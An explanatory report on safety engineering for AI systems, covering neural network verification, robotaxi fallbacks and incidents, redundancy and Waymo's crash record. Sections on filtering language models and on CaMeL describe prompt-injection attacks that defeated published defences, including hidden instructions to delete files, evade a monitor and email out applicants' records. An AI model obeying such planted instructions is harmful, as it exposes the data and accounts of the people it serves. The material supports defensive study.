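A simple network could calculate how hard a taxi should steer back to the middle of its lane. Its input x is the car's offset, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). It has two neurons, h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x), and its output is h1 + h2. The developer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. A quick method calculates the range of each neuron and adds the ranges. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the method only proves that the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose because the method doesn't account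 for the fact that the two neurons can't both be positive.

The verifier therefore splits the problem in two. If x is positive, h2 is 0, and if x is negative, h1 is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof. But every uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2^300 cases. To limit this growth, modern verifiers calculate much tighter ranges and split only where they must.

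Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give results for each set of problems. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on five of those sets.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
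| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems were easier because they allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use operations that are harder to bound, and the designers had removed the easy problems. The traffic sign results are the most relevant to a taxi and the least reassuring. The verifier found an error in 43 of 45 cases and proved none safe. Those networks stored most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save computing power.

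*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026. VGG16 was still the largest network. A new format lets developers state conditions that compare several runs of a network. A carmaker could, for instance, ask for a proof that the car never brakes less hard when an obstacle is closer. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

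A proof is only as reliable as the verifier that produced it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when the verifier reports that none exists, users have to trust it. Under one of the two scoring rules in 2025, the second-placed tool gave 17 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave no such answers. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which seems particularly sensible when AI writes the verifier.

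Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a condition on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. A proof for a taxi's controller should therefore leave a margin larger than any rounding error on the taxi's chip.

### Where proofs suit safety-critical systems

Verification works best on small networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as distance and speed. Engineers can write down what "safe" means for these networks. They can also include the machine's movement in the proof. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for such proofs.

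One test case is a cruise control network with five layers of 20 neurons. The car travels at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. The verifier starts with the set of all permitted positions and speeds. It calculates every command the network could give for them, uses equations of motion to find everywhere the cars could be a tenth of a second later, and repeats this 50 times. A tool called CORA completed the proof in about three seconds.

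The calculated sets are always slightly too large, and the excess can build up. In a test with a docking spacecraft, simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's sets grew until they were useless, so the test was inconclusive. On eight versions of an aircraft collision avoidance problem, CORA proved three safe and found violations in five. Finding a violation before launch gives engineers an exact situation to fix.

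Developers can also train a controller to be easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compared two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states. For small controllers, robust training can therefore make a proof practical, which is a stronger reason to use it than a better score against known attacks.

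The cruise control proof assumes that the measured distance to the car ahead is correct. If the taxi's cameras and lidar miss that car, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the actual situation. Perception is harder to verify because the network is far larger than the cruise controller and nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a car. In a taxi, verification therefore suits controllers, speed limits and the logic of a safe stop much better than perception.

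### Training and filtering language models

Verifiers can check some small networks that work alongside a chatbot. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses two classifiers with about 4,000 weights each, one that recognises customers asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that handles medical queries. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers wrote several paraphrases of a sentence, took the smallest box containing their numbers, and asked whether the classifier was right everywhere in the box. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647.

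Neither a proof nor a counterexample establishes how the classifier treats real customers, because a counterexample may be a set of numbers that no sentence produces, and a customer's paraphrase may fall outside the box covered by a proof. The chatbot's main model is far larger than any network in the competition, so its developers have to rely on training, filters and testing.

To train a model against injected instructions, developers give it documents with commands hidden in them and reward answers that ignore the commands. For example, they might ask for a summary of a product review that ends with a request to print "HACKED", and reward the model for only summarizing the review. This makes the model less likely to obey such commands but doesn't guarantee that it never will.

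A filter is a separate classifier that checks messages before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the customer. If it detects an attack, the software returns a standard refusal. A company can add a filter without changing the model, but false alarms limit how strict the filter can be. Suppose 100 of a million messages are attacks, and a filter catches 90 of them but flags 1% of legitimate messages. It blocks about 10,000 legitimate messages to stop 90 attacks.

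### When the attacker knows the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original studies had reported near-zero attack success rates, usually after testing with a fixed list of old attacks or with automated methods not tailored to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted its attacks to each defence.

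| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
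| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | All |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The tests differed, so the table doesn't rank the defences. Results from a fixed test can also be very misleading. Attacks from a standard list succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the adapted attacks.

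In all the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several texts, scores the model's responses, and revises the most promising texts. In one version, a language model suggests the revisions. In another, the attacking model also updates its own weights whenever a text scores well.

The successful texts were often plain. One that passed a filter looked like an office rule that anyone who reschedules a meeting must delete a certain file. Another defeated Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the harmful action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do the user's task. To get past MELON, the attacker told any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instruction, so the second run looked innocent. A filter strict enough to stop such texts would also block many genuine office messages.

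More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a shared selection of tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on every task.

The study doesn't establish how little effort a successful attack needs. Nasr and colleagues gave their programs ample computing power, and the program that attacked the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a stranger in a chat window usually can't. They argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken in a day on ordinary rented hardware. That is the right standard if one success can do serious harm. For small refunds, raising the attacker's costs has some value, but less than it may seem. If a search takes 10,000 messages at one cent each, it costs $100, and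 if the resulting text repeatedly wins $200 refunds, the first one more than covers that cost.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one layer among several. They compare the failed training methods to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect against new ones. Only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it included.

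Developers have since moved closer to that approach. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker. Attacks on that model, and on Anthropic's models with their filters, succeed much less often than those on the 12 defences, although the tests aren't comparable. But the strongest automated attacker in Anthropic's tests still got past the filters in about one in eight coding attempts. Such an attacker only has to keep trying, so these defences aren't a guarantee.

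### What a guarantee covers

Smoothing and verification provide guarantees only for a stated kind of change to stated inputs. Suppose a carmaker reports that its sign reader is provably stable for 90% of its test photographs within a radius of 1.16. This covers faint noise on those photographs, but not a sticker, a false lidar echo or a new photograph taken on the road. The car could calculate a radius for each new image if it had the time, but that wouldn't show whether the network's answer was correct. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, smoothing may guarantee that no small change to the image will correct the mistake.

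The guarantee also covers only the model's output, so it doesn't show that the system meets the required level, which is defined in terms of harm. For example, a self-driving taxi with a perfectly stable sign reader can still hit someone because it brakes too late.

A proof is therefore most useful when engineers apply it as close as possible to the harmful action. In the roadworks vehicle, they could apply it to the limit on the steering angle, which held regardless of the camera input. In Meta's account recovery system, they could have applied it to a check that the new email address matched the one on file. A few lines of ordinary code can do this check, and a programmer can prove that they reject every address that doesn't match, however persuasive the accompanying message.

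## Designing the system so that one failure does little harm

Neither training nor proof can yet make a large model reliable enough to be the only protection against serious harm. Engineers can assume that the model will sometimes be wrong or fooled, and design the rest of the system to contain the damage. The general method, defence in depth, places several protections between a mistake and an injury, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

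### Guarding the model or trusting it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) compares two strategies. Developers can try to justify confidence in the AI component itself, through careful training, testing and built-in safeguards. Or they can trust the component as little as possible and add guards, simpler parts that check its behaviour while it runs and intervene when it breaks a safety rule. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards for critical systems because nobody understands a large neural network in the detail that lets engineers justify great confidence in aircraft software.

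Guards work best when the safety rule is simple. Suppose a neural network flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain area. A conventional navigation system can calculate the aircraft's position, and a conventional autopilot can turn it back at the boundary. Neither uses machine learning, so engineers can check both with established methods.

A taxi is harder to guard because most of its safety rules concern other road users. A guard can easily calculate whether a path leaves a metre between the taxi and a pedestrian, but only if it has the pedestrian's position. The table shows four ways for a guard to get this information.

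| Source of information | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional navigation | Turning an aircraft back at a boundary | Suits only rules about the vehicle's own position |
| The main system's list of objects | Rejecting paths too close to a listed pedestrian | Anyone the main system misses is missing here too |
| A separate AI perception system | Keeping a wide margin around every object, whatever its type | May miss the same people, and nobody can prove otherwise |
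| Simple sensor processing without AI | Braking hard when radar detects something close ahead | Acts late and abruptly, and prevents only some accidents |

Emergency braking without AI is the easiest of these to verify for a taxi, but it covers too little. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing automatic brakes gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at junctions.

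They therefore suggest combining guards, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it drifts towards danger, and a rigorously verified shutdown system stops it if both fail. In a self-driving taxi, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The emergency brake would register only an unknown obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A safety system between them could change lanes earlier, just in case.

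If the taxi's main system makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours and the safety system corrects nine in ten of those plans, the emergency brake has to act only once in 10,000 hours. The safety case, the argument that the taxi is safe enough, can rely on the brake. The safety system then only has to make hard braking tolerably rare, which takes much weaker evidence to show.

### When two channels fail together

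Suppose a taxi has two perception channels, each of which misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and it brakes if either detects her. If the channels fail independently, both miss her in

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of calculation simplistic, because there is no practical way to show that failures are independent and no strong reason to believe it.

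In a common-cause failure, one event disables several channels. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of nuclear control systems, distinguishes the cause from the coupling factor that lets it affect more than one component. If mud blocks a taxi's camera and lidar because they sit behind the same window, the mud is the cause and the shared window is the coupling factor.

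The most common model uses a single number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from events affecting the whole group. It is the default in standards such as IEC 61508, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). If each channel fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1/10,000 and β = 5%, this gives

0.000005 + 0.000000009 ≈ 5 in a million,

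about 500 times the figure for independent channels. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third channel of the same kind would hardly help. Reducing β to 1% would lower the result to about one in a million. Engineers therefore usually gain more by making two channels different than by adding another similar one.

The taxi also needs a rule for when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a person, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report a person, it has fewer false alarms, but it hits the person if either channel misses them. If the channels fail independently, that happens in about 2 of every 10,000 encounters, which is more often than with one channel.

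Different sensors can still share a weakness. A large mirror on the back of a lorry shows the camera a reflected street and deflects the lidar's pulses, so both may miss the lorry. β also covers only accidental failures. An attacker looks for a weakness that both channels share, so under attack the share of common failures can be far higher than 5%.

Two networks trained on the same data share its gaps. If the data includes nobody lying in the road, both networks may overlook such a person, even if their designs differ. Separate training data would help, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some situations are hard to interpret, and that rare, difficult cases don't run out as developers collect more of them.

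Language models from different companies can also fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that voting or debate among models doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty evidence. Three chatbots that read the same outdated refund page will probably agree on the wrong refund period.

Developers can measure how much a vote helps. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) divides the actual improvement from voting by the improvement expected if failures were independent. Suppose three AI-written programs each fail 10% of the time. If they failed independently, a majority vote would fail 2.8% of the time, an improvement of 7.2 points. If the vote actually fails 7% of the time, the improvement is 3 points, or about 42% of the expected improvement.

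Combining sensors can also introduce new errors. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the software gave priority to one sensor and then another, and kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown". It therefore never worked out her path. Developers now use better methods, but Bloomfield and Rushby say nobody knows how to guarantee how those methods will behave.

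### Detecting trouble while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system during use. Some checks don't require interpreting the scene. For example, a monitor can reject a steering command beyond a fixed limit, or switch to a backup if the perception software takes too long. Time limits also help against attacks that slow a system down. *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the security researchers Anderson and Shumailov, reports that specially chosen inputs can slow language-processing systems by factors of hundreds or thousands.

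Monitors can also collect early warnings. Suppose a taxi should stay at least a metre from pedestrians. Coming closer once may do no harm, but a taxi that does it often may have dirty sensors. If the whole fleet does it often, the design is probably at fault.

Recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data is harder, and a network's confidence score is a poor guide to them. Anderson and Shumailov describe a method called the Taboo Trap, in which developers choose certain internal values of a network and train it to avoid producing them on normal inputs. If one of these values appears later, the input is probably unfamiliar or manipulated. Each copy of the network can have different forbidden values, which makes an attack on one copy harder to reuse on another.

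Anderson and Shumailov argue that detecting attacks is much easier than building a model that withstands them. That may be true when attackers don't know about the detector, but adaptive attacks have defeated most of the filters that researchers have seriously tested. A detector is therefore more useful for signaling when to be cautious than for proving that an input is safe.

The response to an alarm also has to suit the detector's error rate. A detector that checks ten images a second and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 will raise one about every 17 minutes. That is tolerable if the taxi responds by slowing slightly, but not if it brakes hard.

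### A chatbot can stop, but a car has to keep driving

If a support chatbot detects a problem while handling a refund, it can stop and pass the customer to a person. The customer has to wait, but the money stays where it is.

A self-driving taxi travelling at 100 km/h needs about nine seconds and 130 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. Throughout that time it must still steer, detect other vehicles and control its brakes, so it can't simply switch off when its main system fails. The backup system that takes over needs its own computer, power supply and access to sensors, because a failure in anything the two systems share could disable both.

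The fallback should reach a state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Anderson and Shumailov mention that some countries require a simple safety program that slows a confused car to a stop without changing lanes. Stopping in the lane requires less perception than pulling over, but it leaves the car in traffic. UN Regulation No. 185 also contains rules on fallbacks.

A chatbot that stops responding may also endanger a suicidal customer. Its fallback should display a helpline number, using ordinary software that can send the message even when the language model is down. It should also connect the customer to a trained person if one is on duty.

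### When the fallback does the damage

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi ran over her and stopped. About 0.05 seconds later, it started to pull out of the traffic lane with her trapped underneath, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, until its wheels slipped so much that it stopped again.

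The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it began to pull over, as programmed. A side camera showed part of the woman's legs throughout, but the software didn't detect that a person was trapped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that remote staff connected to the taxi only when it was already partway through the manoeuvre. The fallback worked as designed, but for the wrong situation. After any collision, a taxi should probably stay still until someone has checked that nobody is underneath.

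Staying still can also be dangerous. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March 2026, some were in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were, and other vehicles then ran into some of them. Police haven't confirmed that the lost connection caused the stops. If it did, the shared connection was a coupling factor, and a fallback that might be reasonable for one car became hazardous when many cars used it at once.

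Pulling over isn't always safe either. During a storm in Atlanta in May 2026, a Waymo got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, its passenger told the AJC (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). No single manoeuvre is safe everywhere, so a fallback also depends on perception, though the checks can be simpler, such as whether the space beside the car is dry and empty.

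Attackers can trigger a fallback deliberately. Anderson and Shumailov note that protesters could stop robotaxis by walking in front of them, and that a hostile state might block a country's streets by jamming the signals the cars depend on. The fallback can't ignore people in the road, but it can respond in stages. The taxi might slow down on weak evidence of a hazard and brake hard only when several pieces of evidence agree or little time remains. It should also finish its manoeuvre without an outside connection, so that jamming doesn't leave it in a traffic lane.

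A similar problem affects accounts. If five wrong passwords lock an account, anyone who knows Ana's username can lock her out.

### What remote staff can do in time

Remote staff can help a taxi that has already stopped safely, but they can rarely prevent a collision. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*, a signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 50 km/h, a taxi travels about 4 metres while a signal makes the round trip to US staff. If a person then needs five seconds to understand the scene, the taxi covers another 70 metres, three times the distance it needs to stop.

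Waymo's remote staff answer questions from its cars, which can reject the advice. All seven companies questioned by US Senator Edward J. Markey gave similar assurances about dangerous advice, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But the Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin acted on a wrong answer from remote staff. A car should therefore treat remote advice as an input that may be wrong, and keep waiting if its own cameras still detect a stop sign on the bus. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them.

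The whole fleet also shares its remote staff. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out part of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., but Waymo didn't suspend its service until about 5:55 p.m. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests across the fleet, which can detect a shared problem that no car can detect alone.

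Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters she wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, Cyprus Mail, 2026). More remote staff would shorten the queue of cars waiting for help, but couldn't reach cars that had lost their connection. A draft Chinese standard instead requires a car to handle the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网. This requirement is safer because it still works when every car needs help at once.

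### Limiting what a chatbot can do

A company can limit in advance the harm a fooled chatbot could do. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this bounded deployment in their review of AI in critical infrastructure, also titled *SoK*. It includes narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, ways to undo an action, and human approval.

The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. A chatbot that tracks parcels needs to read delivery records, but not to see card numbers or change addresses. When a customer logs in, the company's software can give the chatbot a temporary key that works only for that customer's account and during that chat. Even if an attacker completely fools the model, it can't reach anyone else's account, provided that ordinary software, not the model, checks the customer's identity before issuing the key.

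For risky actions, Ana should also confirm the request through a channel the company already has on file, such as her registered phone. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message, using the exact details of the action. If the model wrote the message, an attacker could make the model describe a change of email address as a routine update. The company should ask for confirmation only for risky actions, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the messages.

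Spending limits cap the loss from attacks that still succeed. If the chatbot can refund at most $2,000 a day across all customers, even an attack that works every time can take no more than $88,000 over 44 days, the time Meta's flaw went undetected. An attacker could also use up the limit to block legitimate refunds, so the software should pass further requests to staff instead of rejecting them.

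Reversible actions give the company time to correct mistakes. It can hold a refund for a day before paying it, or keep a deleted account recoverable for a month. But it can't undo a disclosure, so limiting the data the chatbot can read is as important as limiting the actions it can take.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

These limits don't stop a hidden instruction from misusing Ana's own permissions. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by splitting the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works.

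Suppose Ana asks the chatbot to find the order number in a seller's message and request a refund for that order. A privileged model receives her request, but not the message, and writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the order number, and requests the refund. A quarantined model reads the message and returns the number, but can't use any tools. If the message also contains an instruction to change Ana's email address, the address stays the same because the program has no step that changes it.

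The seller can still supply a false order number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and checks the labels against the company's rules before each action. One rule might forbid any payment whose recipient came from a seller's message.

This protection makes the system less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one AI agent delegates tasks to others. On a set of 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before any data arrived, so the program couldn't add a step when a tool's result showed that the task needed one.

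On a separate set of tasks, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. On these figures, a company using a strong model would lose much usefulness for little extra security. But adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often against an unprotected model than the attacks in this test did, and CaMeL's separation doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

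The remaining successful attacks exploited the way agents passed requests to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues then changed the system to pass instructions and data between agents separately. After this change, no attack succeeded, and the success rate on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

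Simpler versions of the idea also have a drawback. *CapLite* (2026), a design for small language models, stops values from untrusted text from filling the fields that determine an action's authority, such as the recipient of a payment. Without this block, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. The block lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 31.2% to 25.6%, a loss of nearly a fifth.

*INFUSE* (2026) found less benefit. It adapted CaMeL and Progent, a system that restricts an agent's permissions, to agents that control a computer by typing commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of four models. The results apply only to these adaptations. The defenses may have done poorly because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, which makes it hard to write rules for. They suit a support chatbot with ten narrow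 functions much better.

CaMeL wouldn't have prevented the attack on Meta's assistant, because it treats the user's request as trusted, and in that case the attacker was the user. It can keep a seller's message from triggering actions in Ana's name, but it can't verify that the person in the chat is Ana.

### A password reset, step by step

Suppose Ana has forgotten her password. A company could combine these protections as follows:

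1. Ana tells the chatbot that she can't log in. The chatbot can start a reset by passing on her username, but the function has no field for an email address.
2. Ordinary software looks up the address already on file and sends a single-use link there. The chat shows the same reply whether or not the account exists, so a stranger can't use it to find out who is a customer.
3. Ana opens the link and chooses a new password on a web page. Nothing anyone types in the chat can complete the reset.
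4. The software logs out all other devices and notifies every address and phone number on file. For the next 24 hours, nobody can change the account's contact details or send money to a new recipient.
5. If Ana has lost access to every contact on file, the chatbot passes her to staff, who check her documents. The software sends warnings to the old contacts and enforces a waiting period that staff can't skip, because a caller can fool a person too.

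If the chatbot writes its own programs, the company can also check each one before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a program into a map of its possible paths and test rules against all of them. A rule for this case would be

Always(contact details change ⇒ owner has confirmed).

If any path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the model has to revise its program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. The software can only check whether Ana really confirmed while the program is running.

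With this design, someone who completely fools the model in the chat can do little more than send Ana an unwanted email. But if the company sends a six-digit code instead of a link, and allows three codes a day with five guesses each, an attacker has a 15 in a million chance of getting into Ana's account each day. An attacker who tries a million accounts can expect to get into 15 of them every day. To prevent this, the company needs a limit on failed guesses across all accounts, or a link too long to guess.

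The limit of three codes also lets an attacker use up Ana's allowance before she wakes. The software could keep a separate allowance for devices she has used before.

A thief who steals Ana's unlocked phone can open the reset link in her email and read the warning sent by text message, so one theft compromises two channels that look independent. The 24-hour limit still gives her time to call the company from another phone.

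## Showing that the required level has been met

A company can build every protection in Ana's password reset and still not know whether thieves take over accounts more often than it can accept. Before it collects evidence, it should decide what result would be good enough. Owotogbe and colleagues call this an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum probability of error. If the company chose the criterion after seeing the results, it could always pick one that its chatbot meets.

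For a taxi, the obvious criterion is a rate of deaths or injuries, and the obvious evidence is a long record of driving.

### How far a taxi must drive without a failure

Suppose a taxi has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very nearly e^(−pn). To rule out the rate p with confidence C, the developer needs a distance so long that a taxi with that rate would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

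e^(−pn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) / p.

To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, the developer must have the taxi drive about three times the average distance between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to road deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so

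n = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years, provided no one died during the test. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Demonstrating an improvement takes even longer. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving they were safer at all.

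The targets for individual safety functions are also out of reach. The strictest grade for cars allows about one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which would take

3.0 × 100 million = 300 million hours

without a failure to demonstrate. One taxi running day and night would need 34,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would need just over eight years, and the public would be exposed to the risk throughout.

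These figures also assume that the test resembles later use. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Thomas, 2016), a post to an engineers' mailing list, adds that the cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. Driving 275 million miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence of how well a taxi drives in snow.

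### How an update weakens the evidence

A clean safety record applies only to the software version that produced it. Waymo's school bus fault, for example, came with a software update, so the millions of miles driven before that update could not have revealed it.

Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that an update has introduced a fault that kills someone every 10 million miles. The expected increase is

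10% × 10 = 1 death per 100 million miles,

which is nearly the whole human rate, however well the old version drove. If the new version then covers 30 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the fault drops to about half a percent.

Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence after an update. If they can show that the update changes only the passenger screen, the car's driving record still applies. A new prediction model affects almost every decision the car makes, so it needs much more new testing.

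Waymo combines all its software versions in its published crash statistics. It argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, and says it evaluates each new version separately before release. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but the average can look good even when a recent release performs badly.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

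By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's example. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three serious ones where they would have had 58. If the human figures are exact, the 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance, are 79% to 85% fewer injury crashes and 85% to 99% fewer serious ones. The second interval is wider because chance affects small counts more.

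Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes on average over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time.

The reduction also varies by type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
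| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

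Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's rate was 91% lower than the human rate for hitting the vehicle in front and 40% lower for being hit from behind, although the second difference could be due to chance. Their data on cyclists are inconclusive. Waymo's rate was 19% above the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high.

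### How much depends on the human baseline

Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

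The baseline matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues measured 1.27 for human drivers across the urban area, without either adjustment. Against that figure, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower, not 90%. This understates the reduction, because busy districts have more crashes and Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might not report. Even so, the exact size of the reduction is less certain than the fact that Waymo's rate is lower.

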